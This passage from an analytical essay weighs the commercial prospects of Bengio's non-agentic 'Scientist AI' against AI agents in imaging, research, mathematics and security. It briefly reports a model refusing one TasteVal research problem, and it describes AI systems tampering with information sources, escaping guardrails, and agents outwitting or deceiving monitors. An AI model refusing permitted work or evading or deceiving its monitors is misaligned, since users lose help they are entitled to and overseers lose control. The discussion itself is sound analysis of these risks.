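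Without separate payment for AI, a hospital has to cover the cost from its own savings. A Swedish program that halves its readings can do this, but an American clinic usually can't, because only one radiologist reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to cut. Finding a cancer earlier mostly benefits the patient and whoever insures her years later. Some clinics charge the patient instead. RadNet, the imaging chain that owns DeepHealth, has charged women about $40 for an optional AI reading.

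Buyers' caution slows sales too. American health systems took an average of 6.6 months to buy an AI product in 2025, compared with 8 months for other technology, according to Menlo Ventures' survey of more than 700 healthcare executives. But products that could harm patients faced longer reviews. An imaging system also has to work with a hospital's scanners and may need its decision threshold reset.

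### Why note-taking software sells faster

Software that drafts doctors' notes avoids most of these obstacles. The doctor checks each note, so a mistake is less likely to reach a patient, and the hospital needs no new billing code to benefit. Menlo estimates that doctors spend an hour on notes for every five hours of care. If the software halves that time, a doctor who sees patients for 30 hours a week saves three hours.

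American healthcare organizations spent $600 million on note-taking software in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the year before. Software for medical coding and billing came second, with $450 million. The total was $1.4 billion, but it covered only products built on language models and had no category for imaging, so it does not show how much hospitals spent on imaging AI. Supplier revenue gives a better comparison, since spending on note-taking software was almost five times HeartFlow's 2024 revenue. A predictor could not compete for this money because it outputs probabilities, and these doctors need written notes.

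Large health systems, however, told Menlo that they were as likely to switch suppliers of note-taking software within three years as to stay, and they expected the share of doctors using it to rise only from 35% to 40%. Heath (2026), in *Health AI spend doubles as providers invest in clinical copilots, front-office AI*, reports that by November 2026 they were putting more money into other uses, especially front-office work and assistants for clinicians.

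Imaging companies are also developing software that drafts radiology reports. Aidoc's version writes preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). A rival, Harrison.ai, announced a similar product in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Both products have this designation, which gives the companies more help from the FDA during its review but does not allow them to sell the products yet. A radiologist would edit and sign each draft. If that is quicker than dictating a report from scratch, hospitals will have a reason to buy the software even if no insurer pays for it.

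## Whether scientific discovery needs autonomous systems

Reading a mammogram takes one prediction and one decision, but research takes many rounds of both because each result changes which question is worth asking next. Bengio and colleagues claim that their predictor can support research too, and would make goal-seeking agents unnecessary for scientific discovery. AlphaFold has already shown that a predictor can contribute to science. It is less certain that a predictor could match the speed of agents, but any difference in speed may hardly matter in fields where one experiment takes months.

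### The research cycle

Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle. The system starts with data, generates competing theories to explain them and gives each theory a probability. It then proposes an experiment that should help tell the theories apart. People run the experiment and add the result to the data, which changes the probabilities, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose patients with a certain disease have high levels of some protein. Either the protein causes the disease or the disease raises the protein, and the two theories are equally likely. Researchers could switch off the protein's gene in diseased cells and see whether the cells recover. They recover 90% of the time if the protein is the cause and 10% if it isn't. Or researchers could check a patient's old blood samples to see whether the protein rose before the symptoms began. The samples show that it rose first 60% of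 the time if the protein is the cause and 40% if it isn't.

The expected information gain measures how much a test should reduce uncertainty about the theories:

$$I = H(\text{theory}) - E[H(\text{theory} \mid \text{outcome})]$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and *E* is the average over possible outcomes. If the theories have probabilities *p*ᵢ, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

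Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit. Either result of the gene test leaves one theory at 90% and the other at 10%, or 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the test yields 0.53 bits. The blood test leaves the theories at 60% and 40%, or 0.97 bits, so it yields only 0.03. Repeating the gene test would add just 0.21 bits, even if its errors were unrelated to those of the first test, because one theory would already be much more likely. The system therefore has to recalculate how much each test would yield after every result.

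To pick the right theory 90% of the time, researchers need either one gene test or blood samples from about 40 patients. If the gene test costs $50,000 and each patient's samples cost $500, the blood samples are the better choice because they cost $20,000 in total. Information gain doesn't account for price unless researchers include it in the calculation. It also depends on which theories are on the list. If a virus causes the disease and separately raises the protein, but that theory isn't on the list, both tests will only shift probability between two wrong explanations.

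The generator that Bengio and colleagues would train to suggest experiments relies on another neural network to estimate each experiment's information gain. The predictor supplies that network's training data, so nobody has to run an experiment during this training. It picks an experiment, draws a theory according to its probability, and draws an outcome from that theory's predictions. The network learns from the logarithm of the outcome's probability under the theory divided by its average probability. If the protein is the cause, a recovery in the gene test counts as log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a failure to recover as log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32 bits. Recoveries happen nine times in ten in that case, so the average is 0.53 bits, which matches the formula.

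Gwern counts choosing one's own data as a form of agency. He has a point, since a system that proposes experiments affects the world through the people who run them, and the results could shape its later training. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system that maximized its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable, and that one that designed experiments to gain information might tamper with the source of the information. They would exclude tampering from the experiments the system considers and use a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical proposals. These measures may not restrain a very intelligent system. That would make it less safe, but its proposals would be just as useful, and people could still refuse to carry them out.

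### Mathematical proofs from single prompts

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so a system that can't do physical experiments should do best in that science. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Each result took an average of about three hours of the computing used for ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer subscription.

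*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 problems have full solutions and another 27% have solutions to special cases. For 42% of them, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The paper very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model got results on about 9% of the problems it attempted, so if failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, the cost per result was about eleven times higher.

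In nearly every case, the product was an answer. A mathematician can read, check and use a proof without giving the model access to anything. But the model was probably far from a pure predictor. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who credited the company's 2025 olympiad model to advances in reinforcement learning and in using more computing while answering. Willison also quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, who called the same model a "next-word prediction machine" because it used no tools. Both descriptions fit, since the model produced its proofs one word at a time after training that had rewarded success. Scientist AI would give up that kind of training, and it is unknown whether it could find proofs this hard. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders can see little of the search behind the others.

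A mathematician needs a proof of a conjecture, but a predictor usually outputs only a probability that the conjecture is true, such as 97%. To supply a proof, the predictor would have to produce it as its explanation, or guide a search by estimating how likely each step is to lead to a complete proof.

In one comparison, elaborate agents seem to lower the cost of solving problems more than they expand the range of problems that can be solved. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes the full version of AlphaProof Nexus, an agent built by Tsoukalas and colleagues. It keeps a collection of unfinished proofs, which copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro revise using error messages from the proof checker Lean. The copies can also send a difficult gap to AlphaProof, a program that searches through possible proof steps. *Eureka* (2026) reports that an agent in the study solved nine open problems posed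 by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic loop, in which a model wrote a proof, Lean checked it and the model tried again, solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest.

Even the basic loop is a scaffold, but its only action is to run a proof checker. *Eureka* also presents its own proof service, which makes repeated attempts. The service proved 83.4% of the statements in eight test sets on its first recorded run, and 94.2% after restarting from saved work. The restarts helped much more on olympiad problems, raising the total from 5 to 22 out of 24. A record of earlier attempts evidently helps on hard problems, and a scaffold could keep one for a predictor too.

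Google DeepMind has relied more openly on teams of agents. In December 2026 it published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about statistical patterns in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* reports that the proof came from Cogentic, a system that coordinates many agents, under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. He also used another agent, Aletheia 2. Pagano was unusually well placed to guide the work because his doctoral supervisor was Hendrik Lenstra, one of the two mathematicians who made the conjecture (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture*). A week before this proof, Cogentic had produced six papers in a day with no human involvement after the initial prompt (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*).

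OpenAI has also used agents on a large scale. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) covers a solution that OpenAI's agents reached in 88 hours that September. Leech and colleagues contrast the October release with the company's earlier swarms of 10,000 agents. Teams of agents may therefore matter most for the hardest problems, though developers could also be using more computing on the problems they care about most. A fair test would give one copy of the model the same problem and as much computing as the whole team.

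OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding its solutions at roughly $2,000, or about $200 a problem. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean. At that price, a mathematics department could afford many answers without handing any of its other work to an AI system.

### A search through DNA databases

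Biology's best-known agent result of 2026 also came from work on computers. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work if an agent does as much in an hour as a person. As of early October, the enzyme system's function was unknown, and work on computers alone is unlikely to determine it.

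Credit for the CRISPR-like discovery is in dispute. CNN (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work, which the team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

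The answer affects reputations, and it also bears on whether a predictor could have made the same discovery. If people told the agents which kind of enzyme to look for, a simpler system might have found it too. An ordinary program could have gone through the databases and used a predictor to estimate the probability that each stretch of DNA belonged to an unknown defense system. If the agents decided for themselves where to look, wrote new search programs and followed up on odd results, a predictor would have needed people or a scaffold to do all of that. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing the agents' instructions and logs.

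Searching a database also changes nothing in the world, so the agents needed little power to act. Their task required persistent searching, and graduate students would find it hard to match 950 copies of a program that can run without breaks.

### Choosing experiments without running them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is the closest test of a system that chooses experiments and leaves others to run them. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data for a language model and predicting human preferences. The system under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. Another AI system, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison between Researchers. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100,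 a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same Coder and had the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for that problem.

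The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computing two Researchers need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, so it would typically match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, partly because results varied enormously between problems. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight problems. An attempt cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

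To test whether splitting the work reduced performance, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs by itself. Its multiplier was 0.80 alone and 0.84 as a Researcher working through the Coder. The difference is well within the margin of error, though splitting the work could still have caused a loss of up to about 30%. Each attempt cost $101 alone and $190 with the work split. Separating the system that chooses what to do from the one that does it therefore raised the cost without measurably reducing efficiency, which supports the division of labor that Bengio and colleagues propose.

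The Coder, however, was a fast agent that worked day and night. If a person had taken a day to run each experiment, the Researcher would have completed only five in the 120 hours. The Researcher was also an agent that pursued the highest score it could get, kept notes, used the internet and could cancel an experiment halfway through. The 2.3-fold figure measures the benefit of good choices, but it is not evidence that a predictor without goals or memory would make them.

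Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempts, and had them predict the scores. On their scale, guessing that the score would stay the same gives an error of 0.61. Even perfect predictions would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. So a model can choose experiments better than experts do, even though its forecasts of the results could still improve a lot. Some of its skill probably comes from knowing many methods and combining them well, and a predictor would need help from its experiment generator to match that.

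Better probabilities could still improve these systems. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A calibrated predictor should give a small improvement from a single run a low probability of being real.

TasteVal's problems are also easier to score than most science. A biologist studying an unfamiliar enzyme, for example, has no scoring method. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with only four problems the drop could be chance. None of the components in 540 of the models' official submissions were new to the literature, but the same was true of the experts' submissions.

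### Automated laboratories and slow experiments

In an automated laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots run them. In 2020, Benjamin Burger and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that mixed and tested catalysts for making hydrogen from water with light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. The program that chose the mixtures was much closer to a predictor than to a modern AI agent. It estimated how active each untried mixture would be and how uncertain that estimate was, then used a fixed rule to pick the next batch.

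Requiring human approval for each batch would have extended this project from eight days to more than four weeks. With 16 experiments in a batch, the robot needed 43 decisions, or one every four and a half hours, and it would finish only two batches a day if somebody had to approve each one during an eight-hour working day. A laboratory could avoid the delay by letting the fixed rule send the predictor's choices straight to the robot, but the combined system would then act without human approval. Bengio and colleagues suggest a safer version, in which a general predictor could train narrow ones that each cover a single field. The system running the robot would then contain information about catalysts and very little about people.

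Running experiments quickly doesn't help much if the system misreads the results. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists who examined the data argued that none of the compounds was a new material, partly because the software had misinterpreted X-ray measurements. A better predictive model might have prevented that mistake, but better robotics would not have.

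Relying on people to run the experiments a predictor chooses adds time, but the delay matters less when each experiment is long. Suppose a human expert would need 20 consecutive experiments to solve a problem. If a predictor and an agent each choose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the expert, as Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal, each needs about nine. If people take a day to set up each experiment and the agent does it immediately, the predictor's experiments take nine days longer in total.

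| Length of each experiment | Expert chooses, people run | Predictor chooses, people run | Agent chooses and runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 22 days | 10 days | 18 hours |
| 2 weeks | 43 weeks | 19 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 6 months | 10 years | 4.5 years | 4.5 years |

With two-hour experiments, the agent finishes 13 times as fast as the predictor. With six-month experiments, such as long studies in mice, it saves nine days in four and a half years, while choosing better experiments saves more than five years. AI research and mathematics are near the top of the table, and most of medicine is near the bottom. The benefit of better choices is speculative for medicine, because skill measured on AI problems with quick, clear scores may not carry over to living things.

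Agents could gain more time by running experiments in parallel. If a laboratory can test 100 molecules at once, it has less need to choose the best nine. But Jaffe and Sherburn point out that extra capacity only allows more experiments per round, and a laboratory still needs extra time for more rounds of learning from the results. Running 100 mouse studies at once would also require many mice and people to look after them, and software agents can do little of that work until laboratories have suitable robots.

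## How much agent spending a predictor could win

A predictor that saved medical researchers several years might still earn its owner little money, depending on whom the owner charged and for what. There are four main possibilities.

| What the owner sells | Who pays | What the bill counts | Closest existing business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Lenders, insurers, hospitals, researchers | Questions or subscriptions | FICO's credit scores |
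| A component for agents | Companies that build agents | Queries or tokens | API access to models |
| Guardrails | Companies that run agents | Actions checked | Security software |
| Discoveries | Drugmakers and other licensees | Milestones reached and sales | Isomorphic Labs |

People can act on only so many answers, which limits the revenue from selling them. A hospital that asked 50 questions a day at $2 each would pay $36,500 a year, and a predictor would need about 50,000 such customers to match FICO's income from credit scores. Competition would probably hold the price well below the value of the answers, since a new predictor would have neither FICO's private data nor its place in the mortgage rules.

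A company that builds agents would pay only for the improvement over its own model's choices. Suppose it charges $20 for each successful repair, and a predictor raises the success rate from 60% to 70%. The improvement adds $2 of revenue per attempt, but scoring five candidates at each of forty steps costs $3.50, so the company would have to use the predictor only on the hardest steps. The biggest potential customers are the leading AI developers, which are also competitors. They now receive 69% of what businesses spend on using AI, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Menlo Ventures. They might prefer to license the training method and build their own predictor.

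The most a customer should pay for a guardrail is the loss it prevents or the cost of an equally good human check, whichever is lower. If a company runs 1,000 agent jobs a month and one in 200 would do $10,000 of damage, it can expect to lose $50,000 a month. A guardrail that stops 80% of that damage is worth up to $40,000 a month, minus the cost of blocking harmless actions. But if a person could check each job as well as the guardrail does for $15, the limit is $15,000 a month. The limit falls further if the agent's developer includes a decent guardrail for free.

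A share of the income from discoveries could be worth the most, but the predictor's owner might wait ten years for the money and would have to show that the predictor contributed. Isomorphic's customers guaranteed less than 3% of the value of its first two agreements. Some discoveries, such as theorems, bring in nothing directly because nobody can patent them.

### Spending on agent security

Companies already pay to make AI systems safer to use. Gartner (2026) puts spending on "securing AI" at $2.8 billion in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and forecasts $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Only part of this spending goes to checks on agents' actions. The total includes $275 million for governance platforms and $251 million for gateways, and Gartner classifies nearly half as "other".

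These sums are small compared with spending on agents. Gartner's figure for agents in 2026 is $201.9 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog (2026), a site that covers technology markets. Security spending is 1.4% of that. Gartner's figure is larger than Menlo's for all business use of generative AI, so it must cover more. Security spending is 2–7% of the earlier estimate of $40–144 billion for agents.

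In a much more optimistic forecast, Gartner (2025) also predicted that "guardian agents" (AI systems that review, monitor or block the work of other AI systems) would take at least 10–15% of the agent market by 2030. Their dollar value depends almost entirely on how that market is defined. The consulting firm Deloitte expects $35–45 billion of agent spending in 2030, which would make guardian agents worth $3.5–6.8 billion. Gartner's forecast for all agents in 2029 is $752.7 billion, which would make guardian agents worth $75–113 billion. The lower range fits better with Gartner's forecast of $7.7 billion for securing AI in 2028.

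A predictor would also have to compete with established security companies. Gartner expects them to add AI features to products their customers already own and to buy many of the start-ups in the field. A customer that gets an adequate guardrail with its existing security software may not pay extra for a better-calibrated one. Bengio's main argument for paying extra is that a highly capable agent could outwit a weak monitor, while a monitor built from an equally capable agent might itself deceive people. To pay extra for that reason, customers would have to believe that these risks applied to their own agents.

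### An illustrative estimate

Guardrails need agents to check, but answers compete with agents for the same budgets. To see how much of that money might go to answers, suppose every seller withdrew its agents and people had to carry out the work themselves. The estimate below is only illustrative. It starts from Menlo's $77.3 billion of business spending on AI applications and multiplies each part by the share that might survive:

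$$R = 34.0\,c + 25.0\,b + 18.3\,o$$

*R* is the surviving revenue in billions of dollars a year, and *c*, *b* and *o* are the surviving shares of spending on coding, chatbots and other applications.

| $ billion a year | Spending | Share that survives | Amount that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 34.0 | 10–30% | 3.4–10.2 |
| Chatbots | 25.0 | 60–90% | 15.0–22.5 |
| Other applications | 18.3 | 20–60% | 3.7–11.0 |
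| All | 77.3 | 29–57% | 22.1–43.7 |

The range for coding has the best support. In 2025, when the large developers' coding agents earned only about $1 billion, businesses spent about $3.4 billion on other coding products, or 10% of what they spend on coding now. Spending on those other products has since grown to $10.0 billion, or 29% of the category, but some of them are agents too, so 30% is generous. Autocomplete raised software releases by about a third as much as all three generations of coding tools combined, which suggests a similar figure.

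Agents' share of chatbot spending has almost certainly grown since 2025, when agent platforms made up 9% of it. If half of chatbot spending now pays for agent work, and a fifth of that half would survive as cheaper subscriptions, then 60% of chatbot spending would survive. An estimate of 90% would be reasonable if agents' share had not grown. People do still work alongside chatbots. Anthropic found that collaborative use of Claude rose slightly in February 2026, both in the chatbot and through the API.

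But working alongside a chatbot takes effort. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that when people produced blog posts and articles, the median conversation in its chatbot or Cowork took 13 rounds, while the median session in Claude Code, its coding agent, took a single prompt. The requests were similar. Customers used to a single prompt might pay less for a product that takes 13 rounds, so the lower half of the 60–90% range is more plausible.

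Healthcare makes up a fifth of spending on the other applications, and much of it is software that drafts notes for doctors to sign. If a predictor won all the healthcare spending and nothing else, its share would be 20%. It would probably win a smaller part of customer service spending, perhaps a third, because in Alibaba's trials access to advice shortened the average chat by about a third as much as the agent did. To reach 60% for the whole group, it would then have to win a little over half of the remaining $11.9 billion, which is a guess.

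Chatbots account for less than a third of current spending, but between half and two-thirds of the spending a predictor could win. The estimate therefore depends heavily on what a chatbot's replacement can do. So far it assumes the replacement can draft emails, reports and code for people to use, whereas a strict predictor would return only explanations and probabilities.

Anthropic's June study gives a rough idea of how much chatbot spending a strict predictor would lose. About a third of conversations in Claude's chatbot and Cowork mainly produced explanations, guidance or similar answers, and another third mainly produced written work such as documents and presentations. Only 9% of work conversations mainly produced explanations. If a strict predictor kept 9% to 33% of chatbot spending, chatbots would contribute $2.3–8.3 billion instead of $15.0–22.5 billion.

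The other categories would shrink too, because a predictor could not write code or draft a doctor's notes. There is little evidence on how much would remain, so the shares for coding and other applications below are guesses.

| $ billion a year | Share a strict predictor keeps | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0–5% | 0–1.7 |
| Chatbots | 9–33% | 2.3–8.3 |
| Other applications | 5–15% | 0.9–2.7 |
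| All | 4–16% | 3.2–12.7 |

Even the bottom of this range may be too high, because a typical explanation at work uses about a fifth as many tokens as the median work conversation. If customers paid by the token, the 9% of work conversations that produce explanations would bring in less than 2% of the revenue. The owner of a predictor could recover some of the lost sales by pairing it with an ordinary language model that did the writing, but would then have to build or rent that model.

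Both totals cover the whole market and assume that nobody sells agents. If agents were still sold, a predictor would win less, and it would share the market for answers with ordinary chatbots. A seller with 5% of the surviving market would earn $1.1–2.2 billion a year from a system that also drafted text, or $160–635 million from a strict predictor. The estimate leaves out consumers, API access, and specialized predictions like credit scores, which could add to these figures. Guardrail revenue cannot simply be added, because it depends on the agents that this scenario removes.

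### What could change the estimate

Costly failures by agents would make a predictor's advice more attractive. Suppose an agent does a job for $50, while a person with a predictor's advice does it for $120. If a failure costs $10,000, the agent is cheaper on average unless its chance of failing exceeds 0.7%. Companies may have to bear such losses themselves, because *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses from AI. But a $5 guardrail that stopped half the failures would raise the threshold to 1.3%, so a run of accidents might increase sales of guardrails more than sales of advice.

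Cheaper agents would have the opposite effect, since the person's wages would not fall with the price of computing. If the agent in this example cost $10 instead of $50, the company could tolerate a failure rate of 1.1% without any guardrail. According to Software Strategies Blog, Gartner expects agent spending to overtake chatbot spending in 2027, and chatbot spending to peak at $264.7 billion and then decline. If that is right, chatbot spending, which contributes most to the estimate, will eventually shrink.

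Human review could also take less time, which would mostly help agents. In the ten-hour job, cutting review from three hours to one nearly doubled the agent's speed-up. A predictor could earn money by identifying which work reviewers should check, but this would make advice less competitive with agents.

Some buyers need to know how uncertain an answer is. A lender can't set an interest rate based on a chatbot's statement that a borrower seems reliable. If regulators or insurers required calibrated probabilities in another field, they could create a new market for predictors. A market as large as FICO's scores business would add between 14% and 57% to the strict predictor's total.

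### How LawZero expects to pay for it

LawZero has not published a revenue forecast. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in April 2026 that LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that it started with US$30 million, so the $40 million in Be Giant's article is probably in Canadian dollars.

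Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero that September. Riehl (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will help pay for researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had also donated computing resources. LawZero says its non-profit status insulates it from market and government pressures, but most of its promised money now comes from governments.

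None of this would cover the billions that Bengio expects a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models to cost. He plans to use the money LawZero has for a proof of concept that might persuade companies to fund the rest. One experiment would train small models (fewer than about 10 billion parameters) from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. Another would retrain a larger existing model. The result would be more capable and closer to a usable product, but it would lose the mathematical safety guarantee. The first version customers can buy may therefore lack that guarantee, which is what most distinguishes Scientist AI from its competitors.

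Bengio puts the guardrail first because companies could add it to their existing systems without a major overhaul. He thinks competition leaves the leading developers little attention for a different way of training models, even when they have the money. Wiblin suggests that a company that has fallen behind might have more reason to risk trying one. He also reports critics' concern that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

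LawZero's managers have not settled on a final product. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that it might work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere to build its method into their models, or eventually offer an alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. She and Sam Ramadori, LawZero's executive director, declined to discuss how much money Scientist AI could make. Ramadori said they would celebrate even if other companies' models became so safe that "no one buys it".

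If a full-scale predictor costs $3 billion and its owner wants to recover that in three years, it would need to bring in $1 billion a year on top of its running costs. That is 35% of what companies are spending on securing AI in 2026, or between 8% and 32% of the strict predictor's market in the estimate above. Either share is possible, but a lot to expect of a new product. An owner that also sold drafting or agents would need a much smaller share of a larger market.

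Bengio's plans for guardrails and agents suggest that he does not expect sales of answers alone to pay for the system. At his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, an audience member asked how to persuade the leading companies not to develop agents. Bengio replied, "We're not going to be able to do that." He thinks the companies' survival depends on developing them.

LawZero's dependence on donors and governments is much weaker evidence of the size of the market. A non-profit cannot sell shares, so private investors could not buy a stake in it even if they expected large profits. Private investors have funded other alternatives to chatbots. According to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), a company founded by the computer scientist Yann LeCun raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old. Paid contracts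 for LawZero's guardrail would be the first direct evidence of what customers think Scientist AI is worth.
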